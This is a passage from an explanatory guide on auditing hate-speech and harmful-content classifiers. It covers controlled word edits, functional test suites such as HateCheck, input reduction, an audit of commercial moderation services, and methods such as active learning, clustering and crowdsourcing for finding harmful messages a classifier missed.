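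One set of four sentences isn't enough, because "immigrants" is a longer word than "lawyers" and appears in different kinds of text, and either difference could affect the score. Repeating the test with a dozen identity words, a dozen occupations and several descriptions would show both the average change and how much it varies. It also helps to swap one occupation for another. If replacing "lawyers" with "plumbers" changes the log-odds by 1, a change of 1 from an identity word is weak evidence that the classifier responds to identity.

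Some edits produce text that nobody would write. "Gay marriage is legal here" becomes nonsense with "lawyer" in place of "gay", and a classifier may give nonsense an odd score for reasons unrelated to the word replaced. Other edits change whether the message is harmful. A reviewer should therefore label every edited sentence and discard the unnatural ones, without seeing the scores. Someone who can't submit new text to the classifier can look for pairs of real messages that nearly match, but these will usually differ in more than one way.

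Markov and colleagues found a fault of this kind in early versions of OpenAI's classifier, which rated the fragment "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Their testers also found that text with words such as "black" scored high for hate and violence, even when the sentence was about disliking black cats. The team wrote training sentences that combined negative descriptions with either groups of people or objects such as a black blanket, so that neither the word nor the description alone was enough to make a sentence hateful.

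Adding 69,000 curated examples raised the classifier's average precision on hateful content, a measure that covers all thresholds, from 0.417 to 0.551. When the researchers also used a training technique meant to help the model cope with new kinds of text, adding the examples lowered average precision from 0.491 to 0.476, so the benefit depended on the training method.

### Suites of small tests

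A functional test is a set of short texts that check one ability and all have the same correct label. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built 29 of these tests for hate speech classifiers, with 3,728 texts in total. They listed 59 abilities based on earlier research and interviews with 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. They left out abilities with no clear right answer, such as judging humour, because people disagree about whether a joke is hateful.

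Eighteen of the tests contain hateful texts. The other 11 contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, often with only a word or two changed. Most of the texts come from templates with a gap for the name of one of seven groups, so swapping the name produces many controlled edits. Five annotators checked each text, and at least four agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of the texts. Röttger and colleagues removed the remaining texts and all others made from the same templates.

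The researchers tested four classifiers, and the table shows how often three of them flagged the texts in some of the tests. They trained the BERT model on tweets, and SiftNinja was a commercial service. They tested the commercial services in December 2020 and January 2021, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

| Test | Correct label | BERT model | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
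| Strong dislike of a group | Hateful | 89% | 99% | 8% |
| Neutral statement about a group | Harmless | 79% | 16% | 0% |
| Positive statement about a group | Harmless | 78% | 46% | 0% |
| Abuse of an individual, no group mentioned | Harmless | 72% | 15% | 0% |
| Abuse of a group the policy doesn't protect, such as artists | Harmless | 65% | 37% | 2% |
| Abuse of an object, such as a vegetable | Harmless | 12% | 5% | 0% |
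| Statement that no member of a group deserves to die or suffer | Harmless | 87% | 96% | 4% |
| Objection to someone else's hateful words | Harmless | 71% | 82% | 21% |

These results contradict the hypothesis that the BERT model responds to identity words and not to hostility. It flagged most neutral statements about groups, but also most abuse of individuals, which contained no identity word, so either an identity word or hostility was often enough for it to flag a text. Perspective usually passed neutral statements about groups but flagged almost half of the positive ones, so an identity word in an emotional sentence may have been enough to raise the sentence's score.

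SiftNinja scores well on the harmless texts because it flagged few texts of any kind, including only 9% of the hateful ones. A hypothesis about false alarms therefore needs tests on both harmless and hateful texts, because a classifier that flags nothing would pass a test on harmless texts alone.

The average for one test can also hide large differences. The BERT model correctly classified about 40% of the harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, but its accuracy was at least 89% for two of the slurs and zero for the other three. Saying that it "has trouble with reclaimed slurs" would therefore describe the fault poorly.

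A test suite can't show why a classifier fails, but comparing two classifiers sometimes helps. Röttger and colleagues trained two BERT models with the same design on different sets of tweets. The first was wrong about twice as often on texts that mentioned women as on texts that mentioned other groups, while the second did worst on texts about disabled people. The training data probably explains at least part of this difference.

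Röttger and colleagues point out that passing a test shows only that the classifier lacks one weakness. A failure rate does not measure how common the error is in real traffic.

HateCheck covers only single texts in English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends it to ten languages, with 27 tests in most of them and 25 in Mandarin. It leaves out tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) used the suite, which it reports as containing 36,582 texts, to test how well a chatbot classifies hate speech. Someone with a different policy can write similar tests for that policy, and 20 or 30 texts per ability may be enough to expose a serious fault.

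### Removing words until the score drops

Training a classifier on a public test suite can create a new fault through the suite's templates. Markov and colleagues included HateCheck texts in their training data and found that their models might rate the phrase "all immigrants." on its own as hateful. Of the 21 training examples that contained the phrase, 17 were hateful and 4 were harmless, so the phrase alone usually predicted the label.

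To find phrases like this, they used input reduction, which starts with a high-scoring text and repeatedly removes the token whose removal lowers the score least. It stops when the next removal would bring the score below 0.8. The short fragment that remains scores high on its own. In an invented example, "My sister says all immigrants deserve a warm welcome" might shrink to "all immigrants", which would suggest that the classifier gives the phrase too much weight.

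Across the OpenAI training data, this reduced the average text length from 722 characters to 16. Markov and colleagues compared the remaining fragments with the output of other companies' classifiers and with keyword lists, and estimated that about 97% were unsafe. They read the other 3% themselves. Some were punctuation marks, such as full stops, that contributed to the score. Others were long and close to the original text, which suggested that the model had memorised the text.

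The 97% is reassuring, but another company's classifier may overreact to the same phrases, and a keyword list certainly will if it includes them. The fragments are also unnatural text. A fragment that keeps the score high isn't necessarily the main reason for the original score, because another fragment of the same message might keep it high too.

Anyone who can submit text to a classifier can use this method, though it takes many queries. At each step, a program has to try removing each remaining word to find the best one to remove, so reducing a 100-word message to nothing takes about 5,000 queries. It makes sense to reduce only a few dozen confident false alarms, then put each suspicious phrase into new harmless sentences to see whether it raises their scores.

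### Predicting the scores of unread items

Edits and test suites use invented text. To check how well a hypothesis describes the classifier's behaviour on real messages, a person or a language model can use it to predict which messages the classifier flagged. The messages should be drawn from every score band, shuffled, and shown without their scores, and none should have been used to form the hypothesis.

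The predictions give the hypothesis its own precision and recall:

precision of the hypothesis = messages correctly predicted as flagged / all messages predicted as flagged

recall of the hypothesis = messages correctly predicted as flagged / all flagged messages

These compare the predictions with the classifier's decisions, whereas the classifier's own precision and recall compare its decisions with the reviewers' labels.

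Suppose the hypothesis is that the classifier in the example corpus flags any message with an identity word. A reader takes 200 random messages from each band and counts those that contain one.

| Score band | Messages | With an identity word, out of 200 | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and above (flagged) | 6,000 | 120 | 3,600 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 14,000 | 60 | 4,200 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 80,000 | 10 | 4,000 |
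| Below 0.01 | 900,000 | 2 | 9,000 |

The hypothesis predicts that the classifier will flag about 20,800 messages, but the classifier flagged only 3,600 of them, so the hypothesis has a precision of 17%. Its recall is 60%. Calculating precision without weighting the bands by size would give 120 out of 192, or 63%, and make the hypothesis seem quite good.

The last row depends on two messages, so the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 2,500 to 32,000. If a hypothesis is about particular words, a program can search all the messages for them. Samples are necessary when someone has to judge whether a message fits the hypothesis, as with "describes violence against a person".

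A hypothesis should also predict the classifier's flags better than an obvious alternative does. One such alternative is that the classifier simply flags harmful messages. This predicts 5,000 flags, of which 4,000 are correct, so its precision is 80% and its recall is 67%. The hypothesis about identity words does worse on both. It might still explain the false alarms, but the reader would have to test that on the harmless messages alone.

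People and language models may also predict the flags from their own sense of what is harmful and ignore the hypothesis. To check for this, the team can give a second group an unrelated hypothesis. If the second group predicts the flags equally well, the original hypothesis didn't help the first group predict them.

### What prediction tests have found

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used this approach on explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in an older language model, GPT-2 XL. They randomly chose 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 out of 1 in an earlier evaluation. For each neuron, they checked whether sentences that fitted the explanation activated it, and whether sentences that activated it fitted the explanation.

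GPT-4's explanations of neurons had an average precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. One explanation was "days of the week", but the neuron responded to "Wednesday" and not to "Thursday". It also responded to part of a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Explanations paired with random neurons scored zero on a measure that combines precision and recall, so GPT-4's explanations contained some information. But even these explanations, which were among the best, were wrong too often to rely on.

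The earlier evaluation had missed these errors because it used only ten texts for each neuron, five with the strongest activation and five at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Only texts that contain "2001" could expose the mistake. If one text in 1,000 does, the chance of finding any among five random texts is about 0.5%. Huang and colleagues deliberately tested sentences from the whole range that each explanation covered. Their results barely correlated with the earlier scores (−0.1).

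Vague wording also caused problems. More than 30% of the explanations in the full set contained the phrase "related to", as in "pizza and related food items", which leaves it unclear whether pasta is included. A hypothesis about a content classifier should come with a few examples of messages it covers and a few it doesn't, so that two people would make the same predictions from it.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows why a test needs both precision and recall. Its example uses six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a hypothetical neuron that responds to pets.

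| Explanation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If a classifier responds to pets, precision alone can't distinguish the explanation "pet" from the narrower "dog", and recall alone can't distinguish it from the broader "animal". A common check is to show people the highest-scoring items and ask whether an explanation fits them, but this measures only recall, so it favours explanations that are too broad.

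Oikarinen and colleagues then checked 18 measures by making correct explanations too narrow or too broad. A good measure should give the altered version a lower score, but only five did so reliably. The five included the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and ordinary correlation. AUC failed, so it isn't enough to judge an explanation, though it is still useful for comparing how a classifier scores different groups. Oikarinen and colleagues present their checks as a minimum, so a measure that passes could have other faults.

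A poor result can also come from mistakes by the predictor. Paulo and colleagues found that the same kind of test gave lower scores when a smaller language model made the predictions. Before rejecting a hypothesis, a team can have a person repeat some of the predictions.

Even accurate predictions don't show how the model works inside. To test explanations of neurons, Huang and colleagues gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the values of some neurons with the values they had for the year 2000. If those neurons carried the year, the model should answer 2001. In most tasks, replacing the neurons chosen by their explanations had no more effect than replacing random ones.

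Someone who has only scores can't run that experiment. They can edit a sentence and see that changing a word changes the score, but different computations could produce the same change. For example, a classifier that matches words against something like a list and one that identifies which group a sentence is about could give the same scores on every test that uses the group's usual name. Sentences that refer to the group in another way might distinguish these two, but two other classifiers that work differently could still give the same scores on those sentences.

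### An audit of five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues combined several of these methods in an audit of Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language service, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. They sent their queries between March and August 2024, so their OpenAI results apply to a model older than omni-moderation-2024-09-26, going by the date in its name.

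They began by measuring error rates on four public datasets. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments, and HateXplain contains short posts with mostly explicit hate. SBIC and ToxiGen contain more implicit hate, such as stereotypes without slurs, and ToxiGen is partly machine-written. Each cell gives the share of harmless texts that the service flagged, then the share of hateful texts that it missed.

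| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / about 54% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

Hartmann and colleagues report that OpenAI's classifier missed 33.2% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, but this figure doesn't fit the 70.3% accuracy they report for the same test. That accuracy implies a miss rate of about 54%, which is the figure in the table. About half the texts in these datasets are hateful, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic.

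Most services missed far more of the implicit hate, but a service can respond to hate and still miss it if the threshold is too high. Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, yet its AUC was 83%, so it usually gave hateful texts higher scores than harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful texts. Google's AUC on the same texts was only 65%, so lowering its threshold would have helped much less. Perspective's good results on Civil Comments are weaker evidence than they seem, because its developer published that dataset.

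Next, the researchers swapped words for marginalised groups with words for dominant ones, such as "gay" with "straight", and compared the scores. They used about 25,700 pairs of template sentences and 9,200 pairs based on HateXplain. On average, words for most of the marginalised groups raised the services' hate scores, with the strongest effect for LGBTQIA+ people. The effect varied widely by word. "Gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". Words for Latin American people usually lowered the score slightly. OpenAI's service seemed the least affected overall.

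Such effects may come from the training data. In the HateXplain dataset, reviewers labelled as hate speech 85% of the sentences that contained neutral words for marginalised groups. A classifier trained on similar data could learn to treat the words themselves as evidence of hate.

Hartmann and colleagues masked different combinations of words in each misclassified text to calculate each word's average effect on the score, known as its Shapley value. This took more than a million queries. Words such as "gay", "Muslim" and "Jews" often contributed to false alarms, while positive words such as "lucky" and "brave" contributed to misses. However, they analysed only texts that the services had got wrong, and identity words may have raised the scores of correctly flagged texts just as much.

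Two researchers then sorted a sample of about 2,000 errors into categories. Neutral sentences with an identity word made up 6% to 27% of the false alarms, with Perspective lowest and Microsoft highest. Implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of the misses, and hate that referred to a group by an unusual name made up another 8% to 15%. The researchers looked at the Shapley values while choosing the categories, so the two analyses aren't independent evidence.

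The swap results didn't match the error rates in one important case. Google's service wrongly flagged so much harmless content about Muslims that someone who looked only at those errors would probably have blamed the word "Muslim". Hartmann and colleagues also expected that word to raise the scores sharply, but in the swaps it didn't. They suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the false alarms, though they didn't test this.

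## Searching for harmful items the classifier missed

Test suites and audits use texts with known labels, but nobody knows which unflagged messages in a platform's own traffic are harmful, so a team has to search for them. A good search finds many kinds of misses, because a hundred misses of the same kind reveal only one weakness.

The table shows what a reviewer can expect from labelling 1,000 messages in the example corpus, depending on where the sample comes from.

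| Source of the random sample | Misses found, on average | Messages read that score below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| All unflagged messages | 1 | 905 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Below 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

The 0.1 to 0.5 band is clearly the best place to use the first 1,000 labels. But a reviewer who read all 14,000 messages in that band would find 700 misses and none of the 100 misses that score below 0.01. Those 100 may be of kinds that never appear at higher scores, such as threats in a language the classifier hasn't learned. Reading messages at random could find them, but it would take about 9,000 labels to find each one.

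*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) calls such cases unknown unknowns, because the classifier is wrong and its score doesn't indicate uncertainty. A miss at 0.45 is a known unknown, because the score marks the message as uncertain. Known unknowns take few labels to find. Most of the methods below try to find each unknown unknown with fewer than 9,000 labels.

### Reading down from the threshold

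The simplest search uses only the scores. The reviewer removes near-duplicates, sorts the unflagged messages from the highest score down, and reads until misses become too rare to be worth the time. If the classifier scores several categories, each one needs its own list, because the most common kind of harm would fill most of a combined list.

Searching by score works best when the classifier ranks messages well but its threshold is too high. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested the commercial service Tuteliq Detect on invented messages about fraud, gambling and bullying. On the English gambling messages, the service gave every harmful message a higher risk score than every harmless one, yet it recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful ones. Someone reading the unflagged messages from the highest score down would have found all of those before any harmless ones.

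Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, compared two orders of review: from the highest toxicity score down, and from the score closest to 0.5 outwards. They trained models on Wikipedia discussions and applied them to comments on news sites. Starting near 0.5 gave better results across several models and amounts of reviewing time. They judged the results by how accurate the whole system became once moderators had corrected the comments they read:

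new accuracy = old accuracy + share of items reviewed × share of those that the model had got wrong

Accuracy is a poor measure of success for a team looking for misses. Reading 1,000 messages from the 0.1 to 0.5 band would turn up 50 misses but raise accuracy only from 99.7% to 99.705%. Correcting a false alarm also raises accuracy as much as correcting a miss does. Starting near 0.5 makes sense only if the threshold is there. With a threshold of 0.1, the classifier has already flagged every message that scores close to 0.5.

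Whatever the threshold, this search finds mainly the kinds of harm that the classifier half recognises.

### Active learning for rare harm

A team that can retrain the classifier can search in rounds. In each round, it labels a batch of items, retrains the classifier on them, and rescores the traffic to choose the next batch. This is called active learning, and Markov and colleagues relied on it to find examples of rare categories for OpenAI's classifier. In each round of their experiment, they scored 500,000 items of real traffic and selected about 2,000 for labelling. The table shows how often labellers found four kinds of harm among the selected items.

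| Category | Random selection | Active learning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content with threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 times |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17 times |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 times |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10 times |

In a batch of 2,000, that means about 13 hateful threats, while a random batch would usually contain one or none. The classifier had probably already flagged some of the 13. To keep the batches varied, the pipeline also weighted groups of items by the square root of their size, so a group 100 times larger than another supplied only ten times as many items.

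The loop can also reinforce a blind spot. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, trained classifiers to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of their comments. They started with 100 labelled comments, of which 50 were hateful, all about Muslims. This imitates a team that collects its first examples with a keyword search and finds only one kind of hate speech. Each selection method then chose 1,000 more comments to label over ten rounds, and the researchers measured how much hate against other religions the final classifier caught.

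A classifier trained on randomly selected, labelled comments caught 17% of the hate against Jews or Christians, while one trained by labelling the comments scored closest to 0.5 caught 2%. The early classifiers scored such hate as clearly harmless, so those comments rarely came near 0.5 and rarely reached a labeller.

Another method, discriminative active learning, raised the figure to 55%. It trains a second model to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then selects the unlabelled comments that look least like the labelled ones. Of the 101 hateful comments it selected, 94 were about the religions missing at the start. Selecting comments with scores near 0.5 found 69 hateful comments, and roughly 27 of them were about those religions.

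This result comes from only one dataset, and even the best classifiers were wrong about most of the comments they flagged. Another method that looks for unfamiliar items did no better than random selection, and Silcock and Löwe couldn't explain why. On a second dataset, of news articles, almost every method found the missing topic easily. But the result shows that a search guided by a classifier's uncertainty can do worse than random selection. A team with access only to scores can use the better method by embedding the messages with an ordinary sentence model and reading unflagged ones that are unlike anything the team has labelled.

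### Disagreement with a second classifier

A second classifier can point to misses that the first one scores near zero. The team runs it on the unflagged messages and reads those that it flags. What matters is how much more often it flags misses than harmless messages:

gain over random reading ≈ share of misses it flags / share of harmless unflagged messages it flags

Many language models do badly on this ratio because they flag so many items. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of harmless items but missed 54% of harmful ones. The table applies those rates to the unflagged messages in the example corpus, and adds an invented model that flags 60% of the harmful messages the classifier missed and 1% of harmless messages.

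| Second classifier | Misses it flags | Harmless messages it flags | Messages read per miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 920 | 844,050 | 918 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 460 | 99,300 | 217 |
| Invented model | 600 | 9,930 | 18 |

Llama catches the most misses but is almost useless here compared with random reading, which finds one miss in 994 messages. The invented model does slightly better than reading the messages scored 0.1 to 0.5, and it can also find misses outside that band. If its rates hold in the lowest band, about one in 150 of the messages it flags there will be a miss, compared with one in 9,000 messages read at random.

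These estimates are probably optimistic because they assume that the second classifier catches the first one's misses at least as often as it catches other harmful messages. Two classifiers trained on similar data may well miss the same kinds of messages, and a message that both rate harmless never appears in the list of disagreements. A second model with different training data, or one that handles more languages, is therefore more useful than a slightly better version of the first.

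The prompt also affects how many posts a model flags. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human annotators flagged 2.4% of a set of random posts. The language model Gemma 3 flagged 28% of them with one kind of example in its prompt and 55% with another. Even if it caught every harmful post, only one in 23 of the posts it flagged at the 55% rate would be harmful. Gemini 3.5 flagged less than 6% throughout. A model that flags too much may still rank messages well, so the team can ask it for scores instead of verdicts and read the highest-scoring messages first.

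Running a large model on every message can be expensive, so some methods run it on only a subset. In *LLM on a Budget* (2025), a language model labels items chosen partly because a small classifier is uncertain about them. The small classifier learns from those labels and then classifies the rest of the corpus. Small classifiers trained this way were more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen items.

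*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Google Research, 2025) describes a related method for reducing the amount of training data. According to a summary by joejoe1313 (2025), a language model first labels a large pool of items. Clustering then finds where the harmful and harmless labels overlap, and experts label those cases. Both methods save money by concentrating on uncertain items, so they risk the failure that Silcock and Löwe measured. If the language model confidently labels a whole group of threats as harmless, the group contains no overlap, so the method doesn't send it to experts.

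### Neighbours of known misses

A reviewer can use one known miss to look for others by embedding it along with all the unflagged messages and reading the messages closest to it. Any new misses become starting points for the next round. As with grouping errors, the embeddings should come from a separate model, not from the classifier's last layer.

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* describes a search that started from harmful posts the service had caught. The researchers took 336 posts with an image and an automatic label, such as "porn" or "self-harm". For each, they found the most similar unlabelled post in a random sample of 40 million. A reconstruction of Bluesky's automatic system flagged 47 of these 336 neighbours. Two annotators read the other 289 and judged 36 of them unsafe, about one in eight. In the paper's random sample of 1,000 posts, four were misses of the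 types that Bluesky labels automatically. The search found misses about 30 times as often, although four posts are a weak basis for comparison and the 1,000 posts weren't limited to those with images.

The 36 misses had two causes. Bluesky sends images to a commercial classifier that scores them in about a hundred visual categories, and Bluesky's own rules turn some of those scores into labels. For 22 of the missed posts, a category that the rules use scored at least 0.55 but below its threshold, which can be as high as 0.98. Reviewing posts in order of score, from the threshold down, would eventually have found these. The other 14 had high scores only in categories that the rules ignore, so no change to the existing thresholds would have caught them.

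Taking only one neighbour for each starting post kept the results varied. A reviewer who reads the 300 nearest neighbours of a single miss may find more misses, but most will be of the same kind.

*FunnelAL* (Rostami and Goodwin, 2026) studies how to find as many items of one kind as possible in collections of up to 2.7 million images. The system starts with one example of the target, such as a bird species, and one example of something else. It retrieves similar images, ranks them by how likely they are to show the target, sends the top ones to a person to label, and repeats. When too few of the labeled images show the target, it fills 40% of each batch with images on which several models disagree.

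Using disagreement from the first rounds slowed the search on the three smaller collections. On those collections, with one of the two image encoders, there was no significant difference between the full system and a version that never used disagreement. Reading the closest matches first is therefore a reasonable default. However, photographs of one bird species have much more in common than threats do, so a search for threats may need many more starting points, and it will miss threats unlike any of them.

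### Clusters of unflagged traffic

Clustering doesn't require a known example of a harmful message the classifier missed. The team groups the unflagged messages by similarity, reads a few from each group, and looks more closely at the groups where it finds something harmful.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that does this for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. A language model summarises each conversation, a program embeds the summaries and clusters them, and the model writes a title and description for each cluster. An example run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so covering all the unflagged messages in the example corpus at that rate would cost about $485.

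To look for errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5. They then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two generally rose together, with a correlation of 0.71. Clusters with a high rating but a low flag rate likely contained harmful conversations that the classifiers had missed.

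This comparison showed that the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit content, which Anthropic's policy forbade. They also flagged only 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes. Some of the unflagged conversations in those two clusters may not have been misses, since a cluster can contain harmless conversations on the same theme.

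The comparison measures disagreement between two models, averaged over similar conversations. Averaging reduces the effect of random mistakes, but the comparison can't reveal a kind of harm that both models consistently overlook. Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's ratings as correct for this analysis, so their evidence that the classifier missed harmful conversations depends on the accuracy of those ratings.

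Clustering can also reveal harm that a classifier can't catch by scoring each conversation separately. Clio found many accounts asking Claude for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together, which the rules forbid.

This method's main weakness is that it can miss rare harm. Suppose the example corpus has 2,000 clusters of about 500 unflagged messages, and one cluster contains 60 threats in a language the classifier doesn't cover. Ten random messages from that cluster will include at least one threat about 72% of the time. If the same 60 threats are spread evenly over 60 clusters, the chance of seeing one in a sample from each of those clusters is 2%. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is unsuitable for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't be used to prove that a kind of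 harm is absent.

Reading ten messages from each of 2,000 clusters would take 20,000 labels, so a language model would probably do the first reading. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce the model's work as well, by arranging documents in a hierarchy of clusters and using it to choose which documents the model should judge. The method was designed to select good training data for language models, so how well it finds rare harm is an open question.

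### Following user reports

A user report points the reviewer to a specific message. The reviewer checks it against the policy, since people also report things they merely dislike, and sorts the confirmed misses by score, lowest first. A confirmed miss with a score of 0.01 is an unknown unknown found by labeling just one message, and it is an excellent starting point for a similarity search.

Reports can arrive late, and review takes time. On Bluesky, the median wait for a label was 10.8 days for threats and 5.5 seconds for pornography, which the service mostly labels automatically. People also rarely report harmful content that they wanted, or a scam they haven't recognised yet.

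### Asking people to beat the classifier

Attenberg and colleagues paid people to find the unknown unknowns. They had two classifiers, one for web pages with hate speech and one for pages with adult content. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, submitted pages they thought a classifier would get wrong, and other people judged the pages. Workers earned one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each error, with the largest bonuses for errors the classifier had made most confidently.

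The researchers needed several attempts to get the task right. In the first version, workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers began showing them the classifier's decision immediately. Workers then submitted mostly harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find than misses. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong. The researchers solved much of this by splitting the work into two tasks, one for misses and one for false alarms.

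They compared the submissions with pages sampled equally from each range of scores. For hate speech, the classifier had misclassified 27% of the submitted pages, compared with 9% of the sampled ones. For adult content, it had misclassified more than 25% of the submitted pages, compared with 16% of the sampled ones. These percentages understate the effort the method takes, because a worker may look at many pages before submitting one. More important, the workers found a different kind of error. In a quarter of the errors they found, the classifier had been completely confident that a harmful page was harmless, while most errors in the samples had scores close to the threshold.

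Attenberg and colleagues also trained a new model on some of the workers' finds, and it did fairly well on the rest, so the finds must have had patterns in common. The same model did poorly on the errors from the sampled pages, and a model trained on those errors did poorly on the workers' finds, so the two searches were finding different weaknesses.

The finds don't show which misses are common in a platform's traffic, because people can submit only what they think to look for and the pages came from the open web. They are still useful as starting points for searching that traffic.

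Different search methods find different kinds of harm, so it makes sense to divide the labels among them. A team with 1,000 labels could start with 150 for each of several methods and record which method found each harmful item and what kind of harm it was. When a method keeps finding kinds of harm the team already knows about, the remaining labels are better used on other methods.

### Turning one miss into a family

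A single miss may be isolated or one of hundreds like it, and controlled edits to the message can help to tell which. The table shows some edits to the school bus threat from the earlier list of messages. The other messages and their scores are again invented, and the labels come from a reviewer who can see the conversation.

| Message | Change | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know which bus your daughter takes. | None | 0.02 | Harmful |
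| I know which gym your brother uses. | Different person and place | 0.02 | Harmful |
| I know which bus your daughter takes, so keep quiet. | Adds a demand | 0.06 | Harmful |
| I know which bus your daughter takes, and I'll hurt her. | Adds explicit violence | 0.94 | Harmful |
| I know which bus your daughter takes. Shall I save her a seat? | Friendly offer | 0.02 | Harmless |

The classifier seems to miss threats that work by showing knowledge of someone's routine, unless they also mention violence. This happens even when the threat doesn't involve a bus or a daughter. The friendly message scores the same as the original threat, so a lower threshold wouldn't separate them. The team can search the unflagged traffic for neighbours of all three low-scoring threats to see whether people really send such messages.

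Tuzhykov used a more systematic version of this approach to build test messages. Each request to a language model specified the type of harm, the channel, the speaker's role and character, and how explicit the message should be. Varying the role exposed a large group of related misses. Tuteliq Detect flagged 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of bystanders' reports of ongoing harm. The study, commissioned by a software company, did not use the settings that the service offers for such reports, so the service might do better in normal use.

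Machine-written variants need checking by people. Tuzhykov also asked for harmless versions of harmful messages with as few changes as possible. In the first batch from Gemini, another model judged that 38 of 71 were still harmful, and he had to generate them again. Harmful variants can also be too easy to catch. The service caught 93.6% of the harmful messages that Claude wrote, but only 19 of the 28 in a control set that Qwen wrote. The Qwen sample is tiny, but the difference may be a reason to use more than one model to write the variants.

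Markov and colleagues used the same idea for categories that stayed rare after several rounds of active learning. They gave GPT-3 some of the harmful examples they had found, asked for more, and sent the results to labellers. Adding these texts improved the classifier. The classifier got worse when they instead generated twice as many texts as they had labelled examples and assumed each text matched its prompt.

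### How retraining alters later measurements

A team will naturally want to train the classifier on the misses it finds, but it can't then use them to measure how well the classifier works. Suppose it finds 50 misses in the 0.1 to 0.5 band, and the retrained classifier catches all of them but otherwise behaves as before. Recall on those 50 rises from zero to 100%, but recall across the example corpus rises only from 80% to 81%.

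To test whether the classifier has learned anything general, the team should set aside whole families of finds before training. The threat about the gym is a poor test for a classifier trained on the threat about the bus, because both belong to the same family. Holding back a few messages from the families used in training tests only whether the classifier has learned those families at all.

The team also needs a random sample of traffic that it never uses for training or for choosing what to train on. Markov and colleagues tested each new version of their classifier on the same 5,500 or so items of real traffic. Even a set of that size can contain few examples of rare harm. At the rate of self-harm they found in random items, 5,500 random items would contain about five examples.

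Retraining changes the scores of other messages too, so a score band contains different messages afterward. If the new classifier flags most of the misses that used to score between 0.1 and 0.5, labeling another 1,000 messages in that band will turn up far fewer than 50 misses. The team might conclude that little harm is left, even though the 100 misses below 0.01 may still score there. Repeating all the searches on the new scores, including those that don't depend on the classifier's uncertainty, gives a better idea of which kinds of misses remain.

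Training on the worst mistakes can also make a classifier worse. Attenberg and colleagues warn that giving these mistakes too much weight can be catastrophic for some models, much as a few extreme points can pull a fitted line away from the rest. If nearly every training example that mentions a school bus is a threat, the classifier may start flagging parents who ask about the timetable. Adding harmless messages from the same family reduces that risk, and a fresh sample of flagged messages will show whether false alarms have increased.

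The labels from a search can't be used to correct the classifier's statistics either. As Silcock and Löwe point out, the standard corrections need the same kind of sample as counting does, and a search of the 0.1 to 0.5 band gives messages scoring below 0.01 no chance of selection.

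## Estimating how many harmful items were missed

Reviewers search where they expect to find harm, so their finds alone don't reveal how many harmful messages a classifier missed.

### Why search finds can't be scaled up

Statisticians call this problem verification bias. It also occurs in medicine, where patients who test positive for a disease usually get a definitive examination and most of those who test negative do not. Doctors therefore confirm nearly all the cases the test caught but few of those it missed, so the test appears to catch a larger share of cases than it does.

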